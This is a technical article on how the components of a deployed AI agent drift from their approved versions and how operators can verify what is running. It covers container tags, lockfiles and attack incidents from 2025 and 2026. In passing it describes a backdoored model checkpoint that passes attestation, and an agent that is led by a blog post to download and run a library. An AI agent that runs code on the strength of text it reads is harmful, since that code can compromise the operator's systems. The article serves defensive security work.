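# How the components of a deployed AI agent change after a provenance check, and how to verify what is running

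## What a provenance check proves, and why its result can go out of date

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, for example by querying a database or sending a payment. Most organisations assemble their agents from a container image (a packaged file system that holds the program and its libraries), software packages, tools, prompts and a model, much of which comes from other companies. These parts and the configuration make up the agent's *composition*, meaning everything that determines how it behaves.

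Before such an agent goes live, a careful organisation runs a provenance check, which compares each part with evidence about who produced it and how. The set of parts that passes is the *approved composition*, and the set handling requests now is the *running composition*. *Drift* is any difference between them, whether an attacker, a mistake or a routine update caused it. Drift can build up unnoticed because the check happens at one moment, while the agent may run for months.

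### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. When a customer complains, the agent looks up the order, compares the complaint with the shop's policy and pays the money back if the policy allows it. The shop's developers built the agent from six parts.

| Part | How the agent refers to it | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The tag `refund-agent:stable` | Anyone with write access to the image registry can point the tag at another image |
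| Python agent framework | A version range, 2.1 or later but below 3 | The next install can pick a newer release, along with newer releases of the packages it needs |
| Order tool server, run by the shop | An internal network address | Another team can alter the tools or their descriptions |
| Payment tool server, run by a payment company | An internet address | The same, outside the shop's control |
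| Prompt template | A named entry in a configuration store, which the agent reads when it starts | Anyone with edit rights can rewrite the text |
| Hosted model | The alias `support-model-latest` at the provider's address | The provider decides which model answers |

The tag, the version range and the model alias are *mutable references*, names whose target somebody can change. *Resolution* turns such a name into a particular file or service, and the result may be different next week. The framework also brings in *transitive dependencies*, packages that it needs but that the shop's developers never named. Each tool server sends the agent *tool definitions*, which the model reads to decide what to call. A definition contains the tool's name, a description and a schema for its inputs. One extra sentence in the payment tool's description could change which refunds the agent pays, with no change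 to the agent's code.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

The simplest evidence about a part is its digest, a short string that a hash function computes from the bytes of a file. If any byte changes, the digest changes too, so two files with the same digest are, for practical purposes, the same file. The shop can use a digest to recognise an image it has seen before, but not to learn who made the image or what it does.

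Much of the vocabulary for a more detailed account comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for securing the path from source code to finished software. SLSA's *Software attestations* page defines an artifact as an immutable blob of data, usually identified by its digest, and treats a package name or web address as a mutable locator that may come with it. According to the same page, a bare signature, made by signing the digest with a private key, conveys a single bit of information. The signer and the verifier must agree beforehand on what that bit means, such as "we built this" or "this is fit for production".

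Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties signatures to accounts so that developers don't have to guard a key for years. A build job first gets a token from an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that binds this identity to a newly made key. The job signs the artifact and can then discard the key, and a public log records the signing. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer authenticated as that identity at that time, but not that the signer had any right to the account, should have signed this artifact, or signed something good. The verifier therefore needs its own policy on which identities may sign which software.

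A *provenance attestation* replaces the single bit with a signed statement of how, where and from what someone built an artifact. The usual format comes from in-toto, a project for verifying that authorised people carried out each step of a software supply chain as planned. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists artifacts by name and digest, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. SLSA supplies a predicate for provenance, and the levels of its *Build* track grade how hard that provenance is to forge. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists, and forging it is trivial. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to be hardened against tampering during the build.

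The shop can check the image behind `refund-agent:stable` by following SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying artifacts. The shop's verifier confirms that a build platform on the shop's trusted list signed the provenance. It computes the image's digest and confirms that it matches the digest of the attestation's subject. It then compares the source repository, build type and external parameters with the values the shop expects, and should reject any unrecognised parameter. If every check passes, the shop knows that the platform built the image with this digest from the shop's own repository.

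People tend to remember that `refund-agent:stable` passed, although the check verified a specific digest. According to SLSA's guidance, expectations apply to a package name while provenance applies to an artifact, and different versions under one name will usually have different provenance. The evidence for the digest stays valid indefinitely, but the deployment uses the name, which can later point to a different digest.

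The check also doesn't establish the provenance of everything in the image. An artifact's SLSA level is independent of the levels of its dependencies, so an image at Level 3 can contain libraries with no provenance at all. SLSA makes the recursive check of dependencies optional and does not require the list of them to be complete. Some such limit is probably unavoidable, given the number of dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a reference stack of 48 open-source AI projects resolves to 11,508 transitive packages. That stack includes software for data collection and training, so a single agent will need far fewer packages, but still more than anyone is likely to trace by hand.

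Even with complete provenance, users must decide for themselves whether to trust a package. *Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, says that an attestation shows where a package came from, not whether users should trust it. It adds that the decision can depend on how attestations change over time. For example, a user might trust a project because a certain publisher signed its first release. If a later release carries another publisher's attestation, or none, the user can see the difference and investigate, but only if they check again.

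### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. SLSA's introduction compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA to the handling rules that make the label credible. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. It added fields for a digest of each component, the SBOM author's signature and the "generation context".

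That last field records whether the author produced the list before, during or after the build, and CISA notes that component data may differ between these phases. An SBOM made from the refund agent's source code could show the framework's version range, whereas one made from the finished image could show the release that the build installed. Neither would automatically update if someone added a package afterwards. The timestamp gives the date of the latest change to the SBOM's data, so it doesn't show that the software still matches that data.

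A signature on the SBOM shows that nobody altered the list after signing, but not that the list is right. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the new baseline does not cover confirming an SBOM's accuracy, coverage and completeness. An SBOM author who has no access to a component's executable file should mark its digest as unknown, and the shop would have to do that for its hosted model. CISA accepts that AI systems and cloud services may need further fields, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes separate, voluntary guidance for AI systems.

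### Why model weights are harder

Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a file, so it has a digest. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this digest proves less than a software digest does, because it authenticates the file but doesn't show how the file was produced.

With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes close this gap by repeating the build. If the build is reproducible, the same source and environment give a bit-identical result, so a different digest exposes tampering. Repeating a training run does not provide the same check, because GPUs schedule operations in varying order, floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and frameworks choose among different implementations of the same operation. The resulting small differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of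 the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a backdoor. The checkpoint carries valid attestations because the legitimate cluster made it. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different digest, but that would also happen if the original run had been honest, so the mismatch isn't evidence of a backdoor. According to them, SLSA and in-toto move the problem, because the verifier then has to trust whoever signs for the training environment.

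They consider splitting the pipeline the most tractable remedy. Steps such as preprocessing the data or converting the finished file can be deterministic, so a digest can verify them. Only the training step would then depend on an attestation that the developer followed a specified procedure. They also discuss checking whether a repeated run falls within an expected statistical range, and anchoring attestations in secure hardware, though they say neither yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

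Despite this limit, an operator who downloads open weights can detect drift by using the digest to check whether the file on her server is the one she approved. The digest doesn't show whether approving it was wise. The shop with the refund agent can't do this check, because its provider keeps the weights and the shop has no file to hash.

### From the check to the request

A time-of-check to time-of-use bug can occur when a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name. If someone swaps the file between those steps, both work correctly but act on different files. A deployed agent can have the same flaw, with a much longer gap between check and use. Say the shop verifies its image on Monday, and on Wednesday a developer moves the `stable` tag to a new build. On Friday a server fails, and the replacement copy of the agent looks up the tag again and starts from Wednesday's image.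 Nobody deployed anything on Friday, and the records still show Monday's approval. The *exposure window* is the time during which an agent can pick up or use a changed part like this before somebody stops it.

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, published in August, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that the trust decision is "made once and consumed continuously". Every later request relies on the check made at deployment, but the agent's composition can change in between. They divide the control of agents into five questions. Four are about the agent's identity and actions: whether it exists, what it provably is, whether it may do what it asks to do, and what it did, in a form that outsiders can verify. The fifth is what the agent consists of and whether that has changed.

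Oswal and Cadeddu then suppose that the controls for the first four questions work perfectly, but that someone replaced one of the agent's dependencies with a compromised version yesterday. The agent still authenticates with valid credentials and requests only permitted actions, which the policy engine correctly allows and the log accurately records. The four controls miss the replacement because they check the agent's behaviour or identity, not its components. Oswal and Cadeddu trace one action through their own system, in which a support agent emails a summary to a business partner, and concede that every step would run identically with the compromised dependency.

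They believe this affects agents more than conventional software, but some of their reasons are stronger than others. The gap between check and request exists for any long-running service deployed from a movable tag, so it is not by itself a reason to single out agents. Their point about scope is more specific to agents, because an agent's composition includes the model, the prompt template and the tool descriptions, and someone can change what the agent does by editing a tool description without touching a package version. They also raise the problem of attribution. After a wrongful refund, the shop would need a record of what was in use at the time to tell whether the cause was a model error, a manipulated tool description or a compromised package.

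Both authors work at Aurite AI, and the control plane they describe is their own. They report that it runs in a small number of private pilots and does not enforce supply-chain provenance when an agent makes a request, partly because of an unresolved question about delay. Their analysis of agent composition exists as separate developer tooling. They claim no measured outcomes across a population of deployments. The argument that a gap exists can be checked without such measurements, by following its steps. However, the paper does not show how often production agents drift or how much harm results, and it cannot show that a provenance verdict on each request would work well in practice.

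While building their system, Oswal and Cadeddu found that a verifier had verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status depended on the absence of failures, and a disconnected verifier produces none. An operator who relies on repeated checks therefore needs positive evidence showing that each check ran and what it examined.

### Three routes to drift

Drift reaches the refund agent by different routes, and a method that detects one of them can miss another entirely.

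**A reference resolves to something new.** The `stable` tag moves, or an install picks a newer release from the version range, even though no file has changed. The old image still exists with its valid provenance, and the new one may have valid provenance too. This kind of drift happens at particular events, such as a build, an install or a restart. The shop can detect it by comparing the digest the name resolves to now with the digest it recorded at approval.

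**An artifact changes after it starts.** The agent may start from the approved image and then diverge from it, for example when an engineer opens a shell in the container and installs a debugging package, or when an intruder overwrites a library. The agent can also change itself. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical travel agent that reads a blog post about a hotel discount, then downloads and runs a Python library the post suggests. The digest in the registry remains correct because it describes the image the container started from, so only an inspection of the running system can find the difference.

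**A remote service changes behind a fixed address.** The payment company updates its tool server, or the model provider points the alias at another model. The shop's own files are still as approved, and the encrypted connection still proves that the shop is talking to the right company, but not what that company is running. The tool definitions arrive as text, which the shop can hash and compare, but it can't see the code behind them. The shop mostly gets only replies from the model, so it has to rely on the provider's account of what is running or compare the replies with earlier ones.

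Oswal and Cadeddu's examples of change after the check are a pulled tag, an updated transitive dependency and a model endpoint that now routes elsewhere. These are changes to references and remote services, and none involves altering a running container. A control built only around these examples would miss an engineer who uses a shell to change a container while it runs.

Yang and colleagues define the problem much more broadly. They contrast traditional software, whose dependencies developers resolve at build or deployment time and can list in full, with agents that acquire dependencies while they work. They count retrieved documents as dependencies, as well as tools. A malicious web page can redirect an agent as effectively as a malicious package can, but no approval could have listed that page in advance, so there is no approved version to compare it with. Drift detection applies to the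 parts an operator can name beforehand, and harmful content an agent encounters during a task needs other defences.

### Parts that were already bad

A running composition can match the approved one exactly and still be dangerous. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. Suppose the refund agent's framework needs LiteLLM. If the shop ran its provenance check before the attack and a later install picked up the bad release, a comparison with the approved record will reveal the drift. But if the shop ran the check afterwards and approved the bad release, every later comparison will find no drift. The provenance check itself may not have caught the bad release, since a compromised build pipeline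 can produce validly signed malware.

In the first case, a *lockfile*, which records the exact version and usually the digest of every resolved package, could have kept the bad release out. In the second case, where the lockfile would keep the release in place, new information such as a public warning would help, provided the shop has an accurate list of components in which to look up the release.

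Much drift is harmless or even welcome. A patch that closes a security hole changes a package's digest just as a backdoor does, and the shop cannot tell which it has received by comparing digests.

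## Container images: from the approved tag to the running process

The refund agent's deployment identifies its image by the tag `refund-agent:stable`, but the provenance check covered only one digest. Several lookups connect that tag to the process that answers customers, and some can happen again whenever a container restarts.

Suppose the shop runs the agent on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. Each machine is a node, and each copy of the agent runs in a Pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. On every node, a program called the kubelet starts the containers, and a container runtime downloads their images.

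### From the tag to the process

The first time a node starts the agent, the runtime goes through these steps:

1. It asks the registry which digest `stable` points to at that moment.
2. The digest often belongs to an image index, a short file that lists one variant of the image for each type of processor.
3. The runtime picks the variant for its own processor and fetches the platform manifest. This file lists the digests of the image's layers, which are archives of files, and of a configuration file that names the program to start.
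4. It downloads any layers missing from the node's cache and checks them against their digests.
5. It stacks the layers into one filesystem, adds an empty writable layer on top and starts the program.

The index contains the digests of the manifests, and each manifest contains the digests of the files below it, so the tag is the only link that somebody can redirect. If the shop fixes the digest of the index, it fixes every byte of the image for every processor.

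The variants under one tag can differ in more than the processor they run on. In *Death Is Not the End*, Tekin, Suciu and colleagues studied six and a half years of Docker's official images, a curated collection of widely used software. They report that variants may come from separate Dockerfiles (the recipes for building images) and that maintainers may not manage a tag consistently across variants. So if the shop tests its agent on Intel servers and later adds ARM servers, those will run an untested variant, even though the tag and the index digest are the same.

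### When a node looks up the tag again

According to Kubernetes' *Images*, the `imagePullPolicy` setting determines whether a node looks up the tag each time it starts a container. Under `IfNotPresent`, the kubelet skips the download if the node already has the image. Under `Always`, the runtime resolves the tag to a digest at every container start and downloads whatever layers it lacks.

If the shop omits the setting, Kubernetes defaults to `Always` when the tag is `latest` or missing, and to `IfNotPresent` for any other tag or for a digest. The refund agent therefore gets `IfNotPresent`. Kubernetes doesn't update the setting when the tag later changes, so an existing deployment that switches from `stable` to `latest` keeps `IfNotPresent`.

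In the earlier example, the shop approved its image on Monday and `stable` moved to a new build on Wednesday. The table shows which image a node will start after that.

| Event | `stable`, `IfNotPresent` | `stable`, `Always` | Monday's digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes and restarts on a node that has Monday's image | Monday's | Wednesday's | Monday's |
| Kubernetes starts a copy on a new node | Wednesday's | Wednesday's | Monday's |
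| A node clears its image cache to free disk space, then starts a copy | Wednesday's | Wednesday's | Monday's |

With `IfNotPresent`, the shop can end up running both images at once, because each node pulls images independently. Two customers with the same complaint could then get different decisions. `Always` shortens the time that both images run, but it also means that a restart after an ordinary crash can install a new version. The approved image stays in place only if the deployment refers to it by digest.

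### Verifying one image and running another

Many organisations check images with an admission controller, a program that Kubernetes calls before it accepts a new Pod. The controller can reject or alter the request. The check can pass even when the image that runs is not the one it examined.

Suppose somebody asks Kubernetes at 10:00:00 for a new Pod with the image `refund-agent:stable`. The admission controller looks up the tag, gets the digest `a1…`, finds a valid signature for it and admits the Pod. The Pod's specification still contains the tag. At 10:00:03, a build job moves `stable` to `b2…`. At 10:00:05, a node without a cached copy looks up the tag and downloads `b2…`. The log records a successful verification, but the node is running `b2…`, which nobody has verified.

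Under `Always`, the gap after the admission check lasts as long as the Pod does, not just five seconds. When the agent crashes, the kubelet restarts the container inside the existing Pod, so the admission controller has no new Pod to check. The kubelet could look up the tag again in June for a Pod that passed the check in March.

The controller can close this gap by writing the verified digest into the Pod, for example as `refund-agent:stable@sha256:a1…`. When a reference contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to pull the image. The controller has to write the same digest it verified, because if another controller looks up the digest separately, the tag can move between the two lookups.

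Kubernetes creates replacement Pods from a template, so if the controller writes the digest only into the Pod, the template still contains the tag. When a node fails on Friday, the controller will look up `stable` again for the replacement and get `b2…`. If the shop's own pipeline built and signed `b2…`, the check will pass and the replacement will run an image that nobody approved. According to the Kubernetes documentation, some third-party controllers rewrite templates as well as Pods. With the digest in the template, Friday's replacement would run `a1…`. The shop could also have the controller compare each digest with a list of approved ones.

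The shop could also control which workloads get the identity they need to talk to other services. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes an experimental feature of SPIRE, a system that issues cryptographic identities to workloads. With the feature on, SPIRE refuses an identity to any workload that runs an unsigned image. This would stop an unsigned replacement from authenticating, but a signed image that the shop never approved would still get an identity.

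### Comparing the specified digest with the reported one

An admission controller doesn't check Pods that were already running when the shop installed it, and some operators configure Kubernetes to let Pods through when the controller is down. The shop should therefore also check the running containers. It can compare the `imageID` that Kubernetes publishes for each container in the Pod's status with its approval record.

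iximiuz Labs' *Tags lie, digests don't*, a training exercise, starts from a security reviewer who asks how the team knows that the image in production is the one it audited. The learner finds the digest of the running image and pins the deployment to it. This prevents further changes, but it answers the reviewer only if that digest matches the one in the audit records. Otherwise the team has just pinned the drift.

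The comparison can also raise false alarms, because one image has several legitimate digests. The index, the platform manifest and the configuration file each have their own digest, and Docker's tools have traditionally called the configuration file's digest the image ID. The deployment might specify the index digest `a1…` while the runtime reports the manifest digest `c3…`, even though the image has not changed. Which digest appears depends on the runtime, its version and how the image got onto the node.

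To avoid this, the shop can record the index digest at approval, along with the manifest and configuration digests for each processor type it has tested. A reported digest matches if it is one of these. If the shop has only the index digest, it can fetch the index and check whether the reported manifest is listed there. It can't find the index from a manifest alone, because a manifest doesn't identify the index it came from.

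These checks are reliable only if the node has not been compromised. An intruder who controls the node can falsify the reported digest, and detecting that requires hardware-rooted measurement of the host.

### How often tags move

Image tags routinely move. Tekin and colleagues pulled 16 popular unofficial images every day for a month in 2025 and compared them with their official counterparts. The median official tag moved twice in the month and the median unofficial tag once. The sample is small, but their longer history of official images supports the same conclusion. It includes 640,527 cases in which a rebuild picked up a newer base image (the image on which another one builds) without any change to the Dockerfile.

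Even a tag with a full version number can be moved to a different image. Fisher's *Silent Rebuilds* shows a case in which `nginx:1.27.4` was rebuilt and got a new digest under the same version number. He and an engineer from Chainguard, a company that sells container images, found two to six such rebuilds per tag in a few popular official images. Chainguard sponsored the work, and the sample is too small to establish a general rate.

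Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) does not report how many organisations pin container images by digest. Its nearest figure is for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps that developers include in automated builds. Of the organisations using them, 71% never pin an action by hash, and only 4% pin every action they take from GitHub's public marketplace. Datadog also reports that 32% of organisations have used a public Docker image within a day of its creation, so a malicious image could reach users quickly.

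GitHub Actions use Git tags, which name a particular state of the source code, whereas image tags name finished images in a registry. If somebody moves an image tag, the agent can pick up the change at its next start. A change to a Git tag first affects builds that use the tag, and reaches the agent only through an image that one of those builds produces.

In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) looked for altered Git tags by comparing successive archived snapshots of public repositories. They found alterations in 188,713 repositories, or 0.41% of those with at least two snapshots and one tag. Nearly 94% of the alterations were deletions, which tend to cause a visible failure. The other 626,008 were moves, and 68% of those changed the source files behind the tag. These counts are lower bounds because the archive does not record what happens between snapshots.

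Release tags in Git seldom move, so any move is worth investigating. Image tags need a different alarm, because an alarm on every move would mostly flag routine rebuilds.

### Attacks that moved tags

On 14 March 2025, attackers compromised `tj-actions/changed-files`, a widely used GitHub Action. Rapaport and colleagues observed 346 tags in a copy of its repository move to the same malicious commit. Of these, 340 had been stable for at least 148 days, so developers had good reason to expect them not to move. The malicious code wrote the build machine's memory into the build logs, exposing passwords and access tokens. Any build that referred to the action by an existing version tag would run this code the next time it started.

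That attack did not move any image tags, and pinning the refund agent's deployment to a digest would have kept the running agent unchanged. But a build pipeline often holds the credentials for pushing images, and an attacker who read them in the logs could then have published a malicious image under the shop's name.

The Trivy attack of March 2026 involved both kinds of tag. Trivy is a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security, and build pipelines often run it with access to secrets. According to Aqua Security, attackers extracted an access token in late February and kept some access after an incomplete change of credentials. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, they pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, and all seven tags of a companion action, to malicious code.

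The images followed about forty minutes later. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers pushed a malicious image to Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, under the tags `0.69.4` and `latest`. The tag `0.69.4` and the later malicious tags `0.69.5` and `0.69.6` were all new, so `latest` was the only existing image tag the attackers redirected. They moved it again after Aqua Security's first clean-up, and once more on 22 March. Docker puts the exposure window at a little over three days. A Kubernetes Pod that used `latest` with the default pull policy could have pulled the malware just by restarting.

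Pinning an earlier digest would have protected an operator from the moved tag, but anyone who upgraded to `0.69.4` and pinned its digest would have pinned the malware. Docker therefore recommends verifying signed provenance as well. That check would probably have exposed `0.69.5` and `0.69.6`. According to Aqua Security's advisory, the attackers pushed both straight to Docker Hub with separately stolen credentials, and neither had a matching release on GitHub. Docker reports that the attackers pushed `0.69.4` through Aqua Security's own build system, however, and a verifier might well have accepted an attestation from there.

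### What pinning costs

A pinned image doesn't receive security fixes automatically. If the refund agent's Dockerfile named its base image by a general tag, each rebuild would pick up any fixes the base image's maintainers had published. Tekin and colleagues found that official images picked up a new base this way after a median of one day. When maintainers had to edit the Dockerfile to move to another base tag, the median was 74 days. Those edits replaced one version tag with another, so 74 days is only a rough guide to how long a team would take to replace a digest. Maintainers later reversed about 4% of the edits, sometimes because the application didn't work with the new base.

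Chainguard's *Enforce against vulnerability sprawl with up-to-date images* reports that six popular images, pinned and left unchanged, gained an average of 1.3 known vulnerabilities per day. Chainguard has an interest in that number, and many of the vulnerabilities will be in programs the agent never runs, but there is no doubt that known vulnerabilities accumulate in pinned images over time.

Moving tags are not a fully reliable source of fixes, however. Tekin and colleagues found that only 22% of the vulnerabilities that official images inherited from a base image were gone within 30 days of disclosure. Maintainers also stop updating old tags but leave them available, which left 11% of the inherited vulnerabilities unpatched. Users had trouble noticing this because an abandoned tag still works.

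A sensible compromise is to pin the digest and have a tool propose updates to it. Fisher recommends a daily job, using a tool such as Dependabot or Renovate, that checks whether the tag has a new digest and proposes a one-line change. Somebody can then test the new image, and approving it also updates the approved composition. To reduce trivial updates, he suggests closing proposals that don't lower the number of known vulnerabilities, though he hasn't built this step. This filter wouldn't protect against an attack like the one on Trivy because, as Docker points out, there was no reason for a scanner to flag the malicious image.

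Waiting to adopt new versions offers some protection against such attacks. Datadog suggests that a one-week delay could keep out most malicious dependencies, and the bad Trivy images were all gone within four days. The delay would also hold back urgent patches, so the shop would need a way to make exceptions.

The shop will eventually have to rebuild its image, if only to fix an error in the agent's code. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured how much else can change in a rebuild. They repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023, and less than two years later only 72% still worked. They could compare the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with the originals, and only 70 of those images had the same version of every package. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed. Most of the changes were small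 updates, but any of them could matter to a shop that believes it has changed only one line.

The recommended Dockerfile practices that Malka and colleagues tested, including pinned package versions, together explained only about 12% of the variation in how many packages changed. The shop should therefore treat every rebuild as a new composition that needs its own approval. It should also keep a copy of the approved image, because it may be unable to build the same one again. It can't rely on public registries to keep the image. Of the 3,620 original images that Malka and colleagues traced to a registry, 2,079 were no longer available. If the registry deletes a pinned image, a new node can't start the agent, and the shop will notice the outage.

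### Changes after the container starts

The studies by Tekin and Malka and their colleagues compared stored images, so their figures don't cover changes made in a running container. The container writes new files either to the writable layer above the image or to attached storage, and neither affects the digest that Kubernetes reports. When Kubernetes replaces the container, it discards the writable layer, including any debugging package an engineer installed there and the evidence of that change.

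Some images run a startup script that installs packages each time a container starts. Two Pods with the same digest can then run different code, depending on what the package index offered when each one started. The shop can avoid this by installing all packages from a lockfile during the build.

Configuration often lies outside the image too. Kubernetes can store settings in an object called a ConfigMap and present them to the container as files. Red Hat gives the example of an agent card, a document that describes an agent to other agents. Somebody who can edit the ConfigMap could substitute a card that redirects traffic or contains malicious tool definitions, and the check on the Pod's identity would still pass. Red Hat's developers built a way to sign the card in the build pipeline and verify the signature in the cluster. They allow unsigned cards even in enforcement mode so that teams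 can adopt signing gradually, so this check alone would not stop an attacker who replaced a signed card with an unsigned one.

Admission controllers can also add containers to a Pod. Networking software often uses this to insert a sidecar, a helper container that carries the Pod's traffic. A malicious or faulty sidecar could read or alter the refund agent's requests while the digest of the agent's own container remains correct. The shop should therefore compare the full list of containers in the running Pod with the approved list. Kubernetes runs validating controllers after the ones that modify Pods, so an image policy at the validating stage also covers injected sidecars.

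The shop can prevent many changes by setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem`, which stops the container from writing to its main filesystem. The engineer's installation would fail, and so would a startup script that tries to add packages to the usual directories. Most programs need to write temporary files, though, and an intruder can also write to any directory the shop attaches for this purpose.

In the remaining cases, a monitoring program on the node can check, whenever a program starts, whether its file came from the image's layers or was written later. The refund agent should never need a new executable, so the monitor can raise an alarm or stop the process as soon as it finds one.

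This works well for compiled programs but less well for Python, the language of many agents. When a Python agent downloads a library and runs it, as the hypothetical travel agent did, the only executable involved is the Python interpreter, which was already in the approved image. The operating system treats the new library as a file that the interpreter reads. The shop can look for unexpected Python files in the writable directories, but this won't find code that the agent receives over the network and runs without saving.

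## Software dependencies that change between installs

Once the shop pins its image by digest, the packages in that image stay fixed, but the next build may install different ones. A program called a resolver chooses packages from what the package index offers when the build runs.

### How a resolver builds a package tree

The refund agent needs its framework at version 2.1 or later but below 3. When the build runs an installer such as pip, the resolver works roughly like this:

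1. It asks the index which releases of the framework exist, and discards those outside the range or incompatible with the machine's version of Python.
2. It takes the newest remaining release, say 2.4.0, and reads the list of packages that this release needs. Each entry usually has a version range of its own.
3. It repeats these steps for every package on the list, then for the packages those need, and so on.
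4. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, it backs up and tries an older release of one of them.
5. Once every requirement fits, the installer downloads and installs one file for each package.

Suppose Monday's build installs version 2.4.0 of a framework and version 1.7 of an HTTP library. On Thursday the framework is still at 2.4.0, but the HTTP library has reached 1.8, so a build from the team's unchanged source code produces a different agent.

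A new build can also install an older version of a package. If framework 2.5.0 requires an HTTP library older than 1.7, the next build will install 1.6 and bring back any security hole that 1.7 fixed. The result also depends on the Python version, the operating system and the resolver's settings, so a developer's laptop and the build server can get different dependency trees on the same day.

Cesarano and Monperrus studied 48 projects that declare 4,664 dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. They fixed a released version of each project and resolved the rest with each language's own package manager. For C and C++ they counted only direct dependencies, so the total is probably too low. For every line of code in the 48 projects, the resolved packages add nearly four more. Fixing a project's version doesn't necessarily fix the packages it depends on, so repeating the measurement later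 may give a different total for the same 48 releases.

### Pins, lockfiles and digests

The shop can stop some or all of this movement, depending on how much it records.

| What the shop records | What can still change at the next install |
|---|---|
| A version range for the framework | The framework and every package below it |
| An exact version of the framework | Every package below it |
| A lockfile with the exact version of every package | The file that an index or mirror delivers under a given version |
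| A lockfile with digests that the installer enforces | Nothing that the installer fetches through the lockfile |

Pinning an agent framework to an exact release does not necessarily fix the versions of the packages it depends on. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists CrewAI, DSPy, Browser-Use and other agent tools that depend directly on LiteLLM. A team that pins one of these tools but not LiteLLM could still get a new version of LiteLLM in its next build, unless the pinned release requires an exact LiteLLM version.

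A full lockfile prevents these changes. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace an uploaded file with another of the same name, but someone might be able to do so on a company mirror, a cache or a private index. Enforcing digests therefore adds more protection when packages come through those sources than when they come straight from PyPI. One release can contain several files for different systems, so the lockfile needs a digest for each file the organization might install.

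The install command also has to enforce the lockfile. With npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, `npm ci` stops if the lockfile doesn't match the declared requirements, whereas `npm install` can rewrite the lockfile to match. pip's `--require-hashes` option requires every package to have an exact version and a digest. An operator checking whether a lockfile protects her agent should therefore read the build script as well as the lockfile.

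A developer who regenerates the lockfile while a malicious release is available will lock in the malware, just as with a pinned image. The shop should therefore review each lockfile change as a change to the approved composition, including changes to unfamiliar packages.

### Packages fetched outside the lockfile

Agents often start tool servers with a command that downloads and runs a package, such as `npx` for JavaScript or `uvx` for Python. Suppose the shop adds a tool server for currency conversion, and its configuration gives the package name but no version. A new container has no cached copy, so the command fetches the current release and resolves its dependencies from scratch. The agent's lockfile doesn't cover any of these packages, and downloading them doesn't change its image digest.

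Adding an exact version to the command helps only partly, because developers usually publish a package without the lockfile they used while writing it. The server's own release stays fixed, but the packages it depends on can change at each start. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes an attack in March that involved a malicious release. It lists servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, among the software that could have installed that release as an unpinned dependency.

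An agent may also install a package during a task, as the hypothetical travel agent did, and a lockfile written beforehand could not have listed it.

The shop can install the currency server while it builds the image, using a lockfile made for that server, and then start the installed copy. It still has to check the tool definitions separately, because a tool server can offer different tools after a reinstall at the same version. For packages that an agent must install during a task, Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, suggests an internal mirror that holds only approved versions. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), he also suggests blocking outbound connections to anything outside an approved list. Without that block, an agent with open internet access can bypass the mirror.

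### Malicious releases in 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, starting at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM reports that PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital (2026), the technology body of England's health service, gives the quarantine time as 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed until 16:00. An operator searching old build logs should use the longest window, since checking a few extra hours of logs takes little work.

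According to LiteLLM, the attack affected people who installed the package without specifying a fixed version, or whose other software installed it that way. Users of the company's official container image were not affected, because its build installed from a list of fixed versions. LiteLLM believes the attack grew out of the compromise of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner whose image tags attackers had moved days earlier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief say that the release pipeline ran an unpinned copy of Trivy (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The refund agent could therefore receive malware because of a tool in somebody else's build, and that tool would never appear in the shop's lockfile.

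The next large case, in May, was TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports, based on the project's postmortem, that attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages in six minutes. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says in its review that the attack hit the company on 11 May, the same day security researchers discovered the wider campaign.

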